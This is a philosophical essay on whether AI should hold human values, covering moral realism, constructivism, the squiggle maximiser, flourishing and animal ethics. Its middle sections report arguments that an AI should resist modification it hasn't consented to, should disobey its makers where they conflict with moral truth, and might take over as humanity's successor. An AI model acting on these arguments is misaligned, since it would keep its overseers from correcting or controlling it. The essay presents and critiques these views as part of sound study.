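On balance, the dilemma makes it hard for a realist to be confident that our current values match a moral truth independent of us, but it does less to show that no such truth exists. Even if one does, that doubt about our values is a problem for people who train AI systems, because an AI that copied human moral opinions would also copy whatever evolution got wrong. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad examine how arguments like Street's affect the main technical approaches to alignment, and suggest developing a "parliamentary" one. In a moral parliament,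 several ethical views influence each decision, so that no single, possibly mistaken view settles everything.

### What if nothing matters at all?

Parfit argued that if there are no objective truths about value, nothing matters. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought this was a confusion about words. When a young Swiss guest said in despair that nothing mattered, Hare tried to persuade him that calling something important only expresses somebody's concern for it, and the guest was plainly concerned about many things.

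Kahane (2017), in *If Nothing Matters*, describes a possibility that neither Parfit nor Hare would welcome. "Matters" might mean "matters objectively", as realists claim, and nothing in the world might matter in that sense, as their opponents claim. If both are right, nothing matters, and Hare relieved his guest's despair by confusing him.

If nihilism is true, human values are no better or worse than squiggles, or than anything else. But then there are no reasons for anything, including for treating people and squiggles equally. So a nihilist makes no mistake if she keeps protecting her children and switches off the squiggle maximiser.

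### The constructivist reply

Street rejects realism but is not a nihilist. She holds that value exists because living things value, and that nothing was valuable before creatures appeared that took some things as reasons to act. In her view, what a person has reason to do depends on which of their value judgements would survive careful testing against their other judgements and the facts. This position is called constructivism. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, classes it as a form of subjectivism because it makes a person's reasons depend on what they in fact value.

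Under constructivism, people can still be wrong about what they have reason to do. Suppose a manager thinks he has reason to pay foreign workers less. If he also believes that equal work deserves equal pay, and would still believe it after thinking it over, he is wrong about his reasons. Street expects her view to be compatible with any scientific account of where our values came from, because she never claimed they had a special origin.

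She answers the parity argument by rejecting premise 4. If reasons always come from some valuer's standpoint, our concern for people lacks nothing it ought to have, although the words "only a preference" suggest otherwise. A man may know that he would love a different daughter if he had married someone else, without concluding that he has no real reason to pull the daughter he has out of a river.

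Constructivism also applies to the maximiser, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to say that the maximiser is mistaken and not merely dangerous. If its love of squiggles survives its own scrutiny, it has every reason to make them, and it commits no error by taking the earth apart. People have every reason to stop it, but no argument could show it that it is wrong. Some philosophers also doubt that constructivism has the strengths claimed for it. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) raises five objections to these supposed strengths, including its ability to leave room for error without assuming in advance that anything in particular is good.

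### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky's reply depends on what the word "good" means. *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) introduces the problem with a story about a species whose whole purpose is to build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. They recognise correct heaps by intuition and can't say what makes them correct. An ancient leader proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Centuries later, their descendants came to feel that 91 was wrong and scattered them all. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, and the war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 19 next to a heap of 103.

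Unlike the pebble-sorters, the reader can see that a heap is correct when it has a prime number of pebbles, one divisible only by 1 and itself. The heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) were therefore always incorrect.

Some of the pebble-sorters, the Heap Relativists, claim that opinions about heaps merely drift and that there has been no progress. They are wrong, because 91 has never been prime. Most of the others are rightly sure that a superintelligent AI would see at a glance which heaps are correct, but they are wrong that it would then build them. Readers of this report also know that 91 isn't prime, and they probably feel no urge to scatter a heap of 91 pebbles.

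Yudkowsky thinks "good" works in our language much as "correct" does in the pebble-sorters' language. "Good" refers to something like happiness, freedom, love and discovery, though the full account is long and nobody has written it down. A pebble-sorter who calls a heap of 13 correct doesn't disagree with a woman who calls her friendship good, because they are answering different questions. The maximiser, likewise, may know as well as we do that squiggles aren't good, but it wants squiggles and isn't interested in goodness. When people ask whether a human future would be better than squiggles, "better" already has its ordinary meaning, and the answer is yes. Yudkowsky says he sides with humans because they are right about this, not because they are human.

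Yudkowsky's view differs from Street's in a way that would matter in practice. If an AI drugged all of humanity into loving squiggles, and no amount of reflection would change that, Street's account implies that people would have reason to make squiggles. Yudkowsky can say that squiggles would still be worthless and that people would have stopped caring about what is good. This gives him a simple objection to an AI that satisfies our values by first replacing them with ones that are easier to satisfy.

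The obvious objection is that he wins the argument by definition. In a comment under *[SEQ RERUN] The Bedrock of Morality*, a repeat of one of his posts, a reader distinguishes what is right by human standards ("h-right"), what is right by pebble-sorter standards ("p-right") and what is objectively right ("o-right"). The reader grants that torturing somebody to save a heap is h-wrong, but denies that this makes it o-wrong. Street had already made much the same point about philosophers who let our actual attitudes fix the meaning of "good". Another community can fix the meaning of its own word in the same way. The two communities then mean different things by their words, so neither can accuse the other of a mistake.

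Yudkowsky's view indeed can't show that the maximiser is mistaken about goodness, since the maximiser need not be. But the same reader goes on to say that they would rather stay h-right, and never learn what is o-right, than risk finding that the two differ. If a neutral standard did exist and ranked prime-numbered heaps above children, hardly anyone would give up the children. If our attachment to them would survive that ranking, then it never depended on a neutral ranking, and the lack of one doesn't undermine it. A strict realist would have to say that keeping the children was a mistake.

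### Would a very intelligent AI find moral truth and follow it?

If moral realists are right that there are moral truths to find, one might hope that a superintelligence would discover them and behave well without anyone giving it values. This requires the AI both to know what is right and to be motivated by it.

Sekatskaya's paper describes what she calls *natural alignment*, in which an AI comes to share our morality without anyone forcing it to. This could happen if, for example, humans and AIs both found the same objective moral truths, as mathematicians on different planets could prove the same theorem. Even if such truths exist, she sees only "a decent chance" that humans and AIs would come to agree on them, because nobody has settled what they are or how anyone discovers them. Acting on them is harder than knowing them. She stresses that recognising an obligation doesn't compel anybody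 to fulfil it, since a free agent can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. She also points out that an AI aligned in this way would be obliged to disobey its makers wherever their instructions conflicted with the moral truth.

Moral internalists would expect an AI that knows what is right to have some motivation to do it. That may be true of people, since Street's account of evolution suggests that a value judgement that never moved anyone to act would have been useless for survival. But an AI rewarded only for correct answers to ethical questions could learn to predict what a wise person would call right without judging anything to be right itself. An internalist would then say that the AI lacks real moral judgement, but it could still harm people.

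Sekatskaya's other route to natural alignment doesn't need moral realism. Sharks and dolphins evolved separately but have similar shapes because they face similar problems in the water. She argues that any intelligent beings who have to live together may likewise arrive at similar rules, such as a ban on killing members of the group. An AI might also pick up the beginnings of a moral sense from human writing and from its training.

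However, a powerful AI could rewrite itself. Sekatskaya asks why it wouldn't delete its moral sense once it no longer needed people, and answers with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill". The pill would stop you caring about babies and perhaps make you enjoy killing them. You would refuse it even if you were offered a reward and had no fear of punishment, because you care about babies *now*. An AI that identified with its moral sense would protect it in the same way. She thinks this can't happen while developers impose values under threat of modification, since the AI would see those values as constraints to escape. She concludes that natural alignment requires giving AIs rights, including protection from changes they haven't consented to.

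The pill example shows why an AI with good values might keep them, but not that an AI would acquire them, because a squiggle maximiser would just as firmly refuse a pill that made it kind. Giving that maximiser a right not to be modified would protect its preference for squiggles. The rules that help a group to live together protect the group's members. Sekatskaya acknowledges that this kind of convergence depends on cooperation remaining mutually beneficial, which would be doubtful with an AI that could manage without us.

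Stafiniak and Claude (2026), a human and an AI system, distinguish intelligence from rationality in *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*. They accept that the orthogonality thesis may hold for intelligence, which they define as skill at achieving a goal. Rationality, as they use the word, includes the ability to examine one's goals and to recognise oneself as one perspective among others. They think a mind with this ability could discover moral truths, because those truths concern what it is to have a perspective. They are replying to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who doubts that reason is connected to moral truth robustly enough to make all sufficiently intelligent agents converge on it. Their proposal doesn't explain why a mind that understands other perspectives would care about them. A skilled fraudster understands his victim's perspective very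 well and uses that understanding to empty her bank account. Stafiniak and Claude also concede that a powerful optimiser without this kind of rationality could be indifferent to value, so the squiggle maximiser remains possible even on their account.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

In a 2024 paper, Bostrom offers another reason why an AI might restrain itself. He suggests that there may be a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. He gives three reasons to take this seriously. In a very large or infinite universe, other civilisations have probably built superintelligences. If civilisations run detailed simulations of their ancestors, we may be living in one, in which case somebody is running it. And many religions teach that powerful supernatural beings exist. Bostrom suggests that the host may have norms, and that we and any superintelligence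 we build may have moral and self-interested reasons to respect them.

The members don't have to meet. Signals between distant stars take too long for ordinary negotiation, but advanced minds might work out what others like them would agree to and act accordingly. This doesn't require moral realism, since the norms could be customs that sensible minds settle on, as drivers settle on one side of the road.

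Such norms could restrain even a squiggle maximiser. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it would give up 1 per cent of its squiggles by obeying them, but would gain 20 per cent more if the host exists. It should obey if it puts the chance that the host exists above 1 in 20. It would still care only about squiggles, and would stop obeying if its estimate fell below that.

The suggestion protects no one unless other advanced minds exist and care about what happens far away, their preferences overlap enough to form norms, and our AI can find out what those norms are. The norms would also have to favour us. An agreement among powerful minds might forbid attacks on one another but offer no protection to a species that can't yet leave its own solar system. Bostrom recommends humility towards the host, but it is hard to defer to norms if nobody can state them.

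The views in this section differ much more on whether the maximiser is making a mistake than on what AI developers should do.

| View | Are squiggles bad? | Would a very intelligent AI see it? | Must people instil human values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Worthless, whoever wants them | Perhaps, but it might not care | Yes, unless moral knowledge is enough to motivate it; some human values may need correcting |
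| Constructivism | Bad from our standpoint, good from the maximiser's | It could see that they are bad from ours | Yes |
| "Good" names what we mean by it | Worthless, even if everybody came to want them | Yes, but it need not care | Yes |
| Convergent evolution | Bad for any group that lives by cooperation | Probably, while it needs others | At least a beginning that the AI chooses to keep |
| Cosmic host | Only if the host's norms rule them out | Only if it can work out the norms | Yes, since the norms may not protect us |
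| Nihilism | No, and nothing else is either | There is nothing to see | No reason to, and no reason not to |

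## Does giving AI human values mean that only humans count?

Most replies to the parity argument end by advising people to try to give AI human values. Critics may take this as a demand that the rest of the universe serve one species. Whether they are right depends on what "human" means in "human values".

"Human values" could refer to the *source* of the values, meaning whose judgement sets the standard, or to their *scope*, meaning whose good counts. For example, a woman who campaigns against whaling might want whales left alone even if they lived where no person would ever go. Her concern has a human source, since it came from her parents, a documentary and a human ability to imagine another creature's pain. Its scope isn't human, because she cares about the whales themselves. A guard dog that would die for its family is the reverse case, since its values come from a dog and protect only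 people.

The campaigner is trying to help the whales, even though the wish to save them is hers. People who say she is really serving a human interest make the same mistake as those who argue that all kindness is selfish. A father who jumps into a river after his daughter acts on his own desire, but he wants her to live, and he would not be satisfied with a pill that made him stop worrying about her.

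The squiggle argument is about where an AI's values should come from. It implies that an AI needs a standard by which a whale is worth more than a twist of atoms, and that this standard should come from human minds. Someone can accept this and still think that whales matter as much as people.

### The ant queen and the empty theatre

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, takes this view. Like Yudkowsky, he would welcome a future full of strange artificial and alien minds enjoying themselves. But he expects AI on its present course to lead to a future with no fun or wonder for anyone. He tells two parables to explain why he doesn't think the good outcome will happen by itself.

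In one story, life from earth has spread to the stars and is thriving when it meets the Ant Queen's Horde. The humans greet the ants as long-lost relatives. The drones reply that they would love to kill everyone, take their resources and lay eggs in the bodies, but the humans are too strong, so they offer to trade instead. The humans ask whether the ants are sentient. The drones say that the queen is, and that they can't see why it matters. These humans grew up on stories like *Ender's Game*, in which insect-like aliens kill people without realising that each person has a mind, and are horrified when they find out. So the humans ask whether sentient beings don't naturally respect one another. The drones tell them that this is a human peculiarity.

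The ant queen is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. The humans may sincerely wish her well, but that gives her no reason to wish them well. Similarly, whalers harpooned whales even though few of them can have doubted that the whales felt it.

The other parable begins with an AI engineer who doubts that an AI would be obsessed with one thing. A colleague replies that humans would look obsessed to a squiggle maximiser, since they would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilisations and never spare one for squiggles. The engineer then hopes that the AI's values will at least be complex, because he likes complexity. At that moment their system becomes superintelligent. It burns humanity and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, then does the same to the young civilisations around other stars. It uses the energy to stage puppet shows across the galaxies,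 with vaguely human figures whose dances satisfy some abstract drives left over from its training. The shows are very complex, because no two of the puppets' speeches are alike. But nobody is watching, because the AI never had feelings and long ago took itself apart to make room for more shows.

The engineer got the complexity he wanted, but as in Bostrom's Disneyland without children, there was nobody to enjoy it.

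Soares thinks people misunderstand him because they confuse two kinds of desire. He prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate and doesn't care whether an AI agrees. He also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and alien minds to get whatever alien satisfactions they want. He hopes to pass on this broader wish, often called *cosmopolitan value*. He believes that when he says AI must have human values, his critics think he means narrow preferences like the one for vanilla. They answer that a clever AI will care about everyone anyway, which to him sounds like saying it will happen to share one of their very particular tastes. Caring about all minds is wider in scope than liking vanilla, but it still comes from us, and a mind built differently could lack either.

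Soares says he is stating this position, not arguing for it. The parables show that a sentient or complicated mind *could* be indifferent to others, which refutes the claim that sentience guarantees kindness, but they don't show how likely indifference is. Soares also asserts that AI developers are not on course to instil cosmopolitan values. Whether he is right depends on how training works. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has disputed his pessimism, suggesting that an AI might keep at least a little kindness towards people.

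### What human flourishing is

"Human values" can mean values that come from humans, whatever those values are about. "Human flourishing" covers only people's lives going well, which includes health, relationships, meaning and agency as well as pleasure. An AI could take its values from humans and still care about much more than human flourishing, as the whale campaigner does.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) surveys what people have meant by flourishing. Aristotle called it *eudaimonia*, a life of meaningful activity in accordance with virtue, which people develop over time and in a particular society. Confucians put more weight on harmony and obligations to others. Buddhists understand flourishing as freedom from craving and misperception, so a person could have many pleasant experiences without getting closer to it.

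Researchers now measure flourishing along several dimensions. The Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's list includes physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships. The Global Flourishing Study, a survey of several countries, finds that some patterns recur across them, such as the importance of social connection and childhood experience, while some trade-offs depend on local circumstances.

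The dimensions can move in opposite directions. Suppose a widower talks to a flattering chatbot every evening and stops visiting his brother. He may rate his satisfaction with life at 8 out of 10, up from 6, while his only close relationship weakens. An AI that optimised the satisfaction score would count this as a success.

### "Positive alignment"

Laukkonen and his fifteen co-authors want developers to aim directly at flourishing. Some of the co-authors work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but they write in a personal capacity. The group compares alignment research with twentieth-century psychology, which studied illness much more than what makes a life good. Developers have become better at stopping AI systems from doing harm, but a system that breaks no rules can still flatter its users or give them quick answers that teach them nothing.

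They define *positive alignment* as developing AI that remains safe and cooperative while actively supporting "human and ecological flourishing". Their proposals cover every stage of an AI system's life. Developers would add examples of good conduct and ethical thought from many cultures to the training data, from which they now mostly just remove bad material. They would reward traits such as honesty separately instead of combining everything into a single score. The finished system would remember a user's long-term goals and sometimes resist a passing impulse that conflicted with them. Researchers would have to follow users over long periods to find out whether this worked. An AI maths tutor, for instance, would succeed if the pupil could eventually do the problems alone.

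This is a research programme, not a tested method, and its authors don't claim to have a full solution. They also worry about paternalism. An AI that knew what was good for people could easily start imposing it, so they want users and communities to choose what their systems aim at. For example, one family might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and another might choose a different package.

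The paper goes well beyond the human flourishing named in its subtitle. It calls strictly human-centred definitions of flourishing increasingly untenable, citing research on sentience in animals, including invertebrates, and argues that AI developers should weigh human prosperity against the welfare of animals and ecosystems. It leaves open whether AI systems could be moral patients but favours precaution, and suggests that alignment may eventually need an ethics for many species and kinds of mind. It also points out that supposedly neutral safety rules already involve moral judgements. Few people object when an AI refuses to help build a bomb, yet the same AI may be allowed to help someone run a factory farm more efficiently.

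This concern for animals is hard to reconcile with letting users choose, since animals have no say in the choice. If a farming cooperative picks an AI that ignores the suffering of pigs, someone would have to overrule the cooperative to protect them, and Laukkonen and colleagues distrust any central authority that could decide what a good life is. One could treat cruelty to animals as a harm that no community may choose to allow, as most people already treat cruelty to children. But that would partly settle whose interests the AI counts before anyone was given a choice.

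### What AI researchers mean by "human values"

Much of the technical literature uses the phrase without settling these questions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, started from four very influential papers on training AI with human feedback and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They ranked these by citation count and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two team members then read each paper and answered thirteen questions about how it treats values.

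| Finding | Share of the 94 papers | How often raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe "values" | 79% | 75% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Does not say which humans' values | 91% | 80% |
| Describes values without their social setting | 66% | 53% |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

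In a typical set-up, a language model writes two answers to a question, a person or another AI picks the better one, and the developers train the model to produce more answers like the chosen one. Only 29 of the papers gave the number of human raters, which was usually below a hundred. One of the four founding papers stated that its method aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, rather than with human values in any broader sense.

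The figures need some caution. Smart and colleagues put average agreement between raters at around 85 per cent, but the fifteen figures they report average about 70 per cent, and raters agreed only about half the time on the judgements behind the last two rows of the table. All four starting papers are about learning from human feedback, so papers that cite them were likely to rely on preferences. The sample also ends in 2024, and some developers have since written down far more detailed principles, including the roughly eighty-page constitution that Anthropic issued for its Claude models in January 2026.

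Still, the finding that most of these influential papers leave "values" undefined is fairly secure, and it is a problem for anyone who expects alignment to produce cosmopolitan values. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer a short lobster recipe to a longer one that explains how to spare the animal pain, training pushes the model towards leaving that explanation out. The raters have then set the scope of the model's concern without being asked whose pain should count.

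Smart and colleagues want the field to learn from anthropologists, who study what people value in particular societies. That would give a richer account of where the values come from, which is also the subject of their own thirteen questions. They check whether each paper specifies which humans' values it means, but none of the questions is about whose good those values protect.

What people admire also differs from what they pay for. Many people say they dislike animal suffering but still eat meat. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median household in 2019 spent about 3.1 per cent on gifts and charity, and most of the rest on housing, transport and other things for itself. An AI that did what its owner wanted would be rather like a large increase in the owner's wealth, and people who hire help usually want it to work for them, not for all sentient life.

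One reply is that people eventually satisfy their selfish wants, so very rich people would have plenty left over for their ideals. The evidence for this is thin, since people today are far richer than their ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger share of their income. More hopefully, people can act on their ideals once doing so becomes cheap. The International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling in 1982, long after petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced most whale oil. But if AI systems turned out to work better when they could suffer, sparing them would cost their owners money.

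### Four positions

People who disagree about what AI should serve mostly hold one of four positions, or something close to one.

One view is that AI is a tool and should serve only the good of human beings. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by two departments of the Holy See, describes AI as "a tool, not a person" and insists that technology must serve the human person. It bases a person's worth on being made in the image of God and not on any ability, so an unconscious patient has full dignity and no machine could gain it through intelligence. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) also concerns human dignity and how to safeguard the human person in the time of AI.

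The label doesn't fit the Vatican perfectly. *Antiqua et Nova* also calls on people to care for creation and to avoid uses of AI that harm the environment, and it takes its standard from God's plan, which people are supposed to discover rather than invent. The commercial version of the position is purer, because an AI does what its customers want and animals matter only if the customers care about them.

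*Inclusive human values.* On this view, the standard comes from people, but other beings count because people care about them, or would if they learned more, thought longer and corrected their mistakes. Soares and Yudkowsky hold this view, as do Laukkonen and colleagues, who put more emphasis on users' choices. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, and act on that. If a wiser humanity would protect whales, the AI would protect them even while most people were still indifferent.

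*Impartial good* is the view that equal interests count equally, no matter who has them or how people feel about it. Utilitarians such as de Lazari-Radek and Singer hold this view.

Supporters of succession think that AI should eventually take control of the future, and that its own judgement should then set the standard. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that people should prepare for such a succession instead of fearing it.

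Suppose that an AI in charge of shipping can save money by sending its vessels through a bay where whales give birth.

| Position | Whose judgement decides | Would the AI avoid the bay? |
|---|---|---|
| People only | Its users or the public; for the Vatican, God's plan | Only if people would lose by it, or have a duty to care for the whales |
| Inclusive human values | People, on reflection | If people who had thought it through would accept the cost |
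| Impartial good | Reason or moral truth | If the whales would lose more than people would gain |
| Succession | The AI | That would be up to the AI |

Inclusive human values and the impartial good often lead to the same decision, but not always. Suppose that sending ships through the bay would benefit people by 10 units and harm the whales by 15, and that people, even after long reflection, would give a whale's interests half the weight of their own. Under inclusive human values, the harm counts as only 7.5, so the ships go through, whereas under the impartial view it counts as the full 15, so they go round. Knowing that the values came from humans doesn't settle whether people are morally entitled to discount the whales' interests.

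The impartial good and succession are also easy to confuse, because both deny that people have a special claim on the future. But someone who believes in the impartial good could want humans to stay in charge for ever, if she thought machines were more likely than people to ignore the interests of whales.

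## Is it right to put humans before animals and artificial minds?

"Putting humans first" can mean giving human interests extra weight or giving all other interests no weight. In the shipping example, the ships went through the bay when whales' interests had half weight. At three-quarters weight, the whales' loss would count as 11.25 units against people's gain of 10, so the ships would go round. Both weights put humans first, but only someone who gives whales no weight would send the ships through to save a single litre of fuel however many whales died.

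Most arguments for human priority support a weight somewhere between zero and one. They are much weaker as arguments for zero.

### Loyalty to one's own species

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of human priority in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death in 2003. He first rejects the traditional defence, that humans have a special place in the universe. Williams thinks the universe has no point of view, so nothing can be important or unimportant to it. In his view, people who feel that human life is absurd because space is so big make the same mistake as people who think the universe admires us. He finds it unsurprising that humans are important to humans.

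Critics reply that a preference for humans with no further reason behind it is a prejudice, like racism. Williams answers that racism works differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they seldom said only "he's black". They claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false and helped keep racists in power. But people who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building send help without asking how intelligent they are. "It's a human being" is already their reason, so there is no false claim behind it to expose. Williams admits that this doesn't prove that the preference isn't a prejudice.

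He also thinks the critics' own values have no firmer basis. Suppose a critic says that rationality and self-awareness matter but species doesn't. If these qualities matter because people care about them, then being human matters too, because people also care about that. If the world is simply better for containing them, the critic is appealing to the cosmic point of view again. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams on this point and adds that someone may still value rationality and not humanity, as long as she doesn't think her view is better justified.

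Williams ends with a story about well-meaning visitors from space who are wiser than we are and conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us. He thinks people could resist out of loyalty to their species, as a small nation might resist absorption by a larger one. He suspects that someone who rejects such loyalty would have to help the visitors.

Giving humans priority doesn't mean giving animals no weight. Williams points out that animals can't demand justifications from us, so humans will always act as their trustees. A good trustee doesn't ignore the interests in their care. Williams also regards sympathy for animals as a human disposition that people have reason to extend.

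### Family, and what people can claim from AI

In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), the AI researcher Nina Panickssery defends a preference for her own kind against people who would gladly let a superior AI replace humanity. They often ask her why value should depend on having a body of flesh, and she agrees that this would be hard to justify. But she wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder people, and she feels the same way about her species.

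She accepts that humanity may change a great deal, as long as each generation comes from the last and approves of the next. She compares this with our own evolution from apes, and contrasts it with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The chimps have then lost their future, even though the llamas may be better than they are.

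Panickssery calls her preference hardwired. One commenter replied that he has a hardwired wish to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. He is right that having an impulse doesn't mean endorsing it. But most people who think about their love for their families do endorse it, which isn't true of the urge to hurt opponents.

Whom a preference for one's own kind favors depends on who holds it. Panickssery says she values her family above yours but would find it odd to demand that you also value her family above your own. If an AI learned the general rule "put your own kind first", it would put AIs first. Its designers would have to give it a special concern for humans, even though it isn't human. Family feeling explains why people would want such an AI, but it couldn't be the AI's own reason for favoring humans.

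The family analogy also limits what people may do. A mother may pay for her daughter's piano lessons while other children go without, and may rescue her daughter from a river before other children, but she may not take a kidney from the boy next door because her daughter needs one. The analogy supports giving humans extra weight and a right to refuse to be replaced, but it does not justify ignoring other beings.

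Another argument is that AI owes people its service because engineers build it, the public wrote much of the text it learns from, and everybody will have to live with the results. This is a good reason to give people the first share of the benefits, but it doesn't justify harming others. A town that builds a dam may supply its own homes first, but it may not flood the village downstream. And if having to live with the results gives someone a claim on AI, animals have that claim too. An AI that controls the light, air and feed in a barn controls a hen's life more completely than AI controls any person's.

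Any of these arguments would need another premise to justify a weight of zero. One possible premise is that animals have no interests, but that is hard to believe of a pig squealing in pain. Another is that only those who can make and keep agreements have moral claims, but that would exclude babies too.

### Singer's reply

In *All Animals Are Equal* (1974), Peter Singer argued against giving humans priority. He began with the movements that had recently won more equality for black Americans and other groups, and asked readers to extend the same principle to animals. His book *Animal Liberation* followed in 1975. According to *Science and Speciesism*, he took the word "speciesism" from Richard Ryder, who had turned down an invitation to co-write *Animal Liberation*. Singer defined speciesism as a bias in favour of one's own species and against the interests of others.

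*Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* explains that Singer intends equal consideration of interests to be a rule for how to treat people, since people don't have equal abilities. A professor's headache matters no more than the equally bad headache of a man who can't read. If cleverness doesn't make one person's headache matter more than another's, it is hard to see why it should make a person's headache matter more than a pig's.

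Singer objects to giving the same pain less weight because of the sufferer's species. He doesn't conclude that people should treat pigs and humans alike, since a pig has no interest in voting, for example. He also thinks it is usually worse to kill a being that understands itself as having a past and a future, so he can agree that firefighters should save the child before the hamster.

His best-known argument concerns humans with limited capacities. The American philosopher Cora Diamond, a critic of this way of reasoning, describes it in *Eating Meat and Eating People*. Suppose researchers say they may experiment on a monkey because monkeys can't talk. Babies can't talk either, and some people with severe brain damage never will. If lack of speech justifies experimenting on the monkey, it also justifies experimenting on them. The researchers could cite a different ability, but many animals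 share any ability that every human has, such as the ability to feel pain.

This argument succeeds against the laboratory's position but not against Williams's, which never relied on abilities. He thinks a baby deserves protection because it is a human baby, whether or not anyone has tested its abilities. Grau cites Diamond's observation that people don't eat their dead. They refrain because of what it means to be human, since a corpse can't reason.

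This reply means Williams can't point to anything about the monkey that makes its pain count for less. It counts for less because humans are the ones deciding. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university course notes, asks why this loyalty is acceptable when loyalty to one's race is not. Williams's own comparison with ethnic and cultural loyalty suggests, as a partial answer, that loyalty looks much better as a reason to preserve something than as a reason to harm outsiders. Decent people let a minority keep its language and customs, for example, but don't let it enslave its neighbours.

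Williams also attacked the idea of an impartial observer who takes on all the suffering in the world. He thought such an observer would find the suffering unendurable and want to destroy the planet. Singer replied that he had never cared only about suffering, and that an observer who also counted happiness would have to be an extreme pessimist to want that. Grau answers that Williams meant that nobody who really felt everyone's pain would stay sane, whatever pleasures came with it, so we should doubt such a figure's authority over how to live.

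Grau may be right about what Williams meant, but Singer's argument doesn't require anyone to feel all that pain. Impartiality is a rule about weighing interests, and people can follow it fairly well in jobs that require it. An emergency nurse can give equal priority to two equally bad fractures without feeling the pain of either, and still love her own children more than her patients.

Singer says of the visitors from space that it is far-fetched to imagine a fair and well-informed judge finding no alternative to removing humanity. But if that were really so, he thinks we should side with what is right and not with our tribe. Most people would probably resist anyway, and Williams gives them a reason that isn't mere selfishness. However, that reason applies to a species defending itself against others who want to remove or remake it. It doesn't cover farming chickens, where people are in the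 position of the visitors and are less benevolent.

### Farmed animals

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and about nine in ten are chickens. That is roughly ten animals for every person alive. Fish are harder to count because the industry records them by weight. Mood, Lara, Boyland and Brooke (2023) estimated that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019.

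With numbers like these, giving even a small weight to animals' interests can change what people ought to do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cheap chicken gives a family one unit more enjoyment than a meal of beans, and that the bird's weeks in a crowded shed do it 20 units of harm. Buying the chicken then does more good than harm only if the bird's interests get less than a twentieth of the weight of human ones. Someone who gives human interests ten times as much weight as a chicken's should still choose the beans.

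In Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas*, Singer describes farming as one powerful species using others for its own ends, with little or no concern for them. He adds that people are inconsistent in how they treat different animal species. An AI that learned its values from present human wants could pick up both attitudes. It might save a family's dog at great expense while helping a farm fit more pigs into the same building, even though pigs are hardly less sensitive than dogs.

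Advanced AI could also make the treatment of farm animals worse. If AI makes people richer, more of them will be able to afford meat every day. An AI farm manager that counted only profit would treat a lame hen only if that cost less than the lost eggs. It might breed birds that grow faster, even if their legs gave way under them. This would be the same kind of indifference that makes the squiggle maximiser dangerous, but it would come from supplying what people already buy.

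The outcome could be better if AI helped someone grow good meat from cells for less than the price of chicken. People could then have what they want without keeping hens in sheds. But the hens would be protected only as long as the meat grown from cells stayed cheaper.

A common defence of farming is that the animals would not exist without it. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen remarked that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. Singer answers him in the chapter *Taking Life* (National Humanities Center, 2011) with an imagined society that rears human clones for their organs and uses the proceeds to rear more. When a Buddhist minority objects, a defender replies, as Stephen did, that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for organs than the clone, since in a Buddhist world there would be no clones. Hardly anyone would accept this argument. Anyone who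 accepts it for pigs needs a reason to treat pigs and clones differently, and if the only reason is species, the defence adds nothing to the claim that humans come first.

People also have a selfish reason to care what an AI learns about animals. *The existential risk of speciesist bias in AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that teaching AI to value every kind of intelligence would make it safer for us to live alongside it. A commenter distinguished two rules an AI might learn: that any species less intelligent than humans matters less, or that any species less intelligent than *one's own* matters less. Both rules rank chickens below people, so an AI could learn either from the way we farm, but only the second would lead a superintelligence to rank people below itself. Nobody knows whether an AI would generalise this way, but the possibility is a reason not to teach it that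 intelligence decides whose suffering counts.

### Should animals have a say in what AI does?

In 2023, the philosopher Adrià Moret objected that Yudkowsky's proposal to follow the wishes of a wiser humanity leaves out everyone else a superintelligence could affect. His paper *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes that the AI consult the improved wishes of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that can feel. Protecting animals would then not have to depend on human goodwill.

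Defenders of the original proposal can reply that a wiser humanity would take care of animals anyway. Moret thinks we shouldn't rely on that. Including animals would change little if wiser humans would make much the same choices, but if they wouldn't, leaving animals out could lead to suffering on an enormous scale, with nobody in a position to object.

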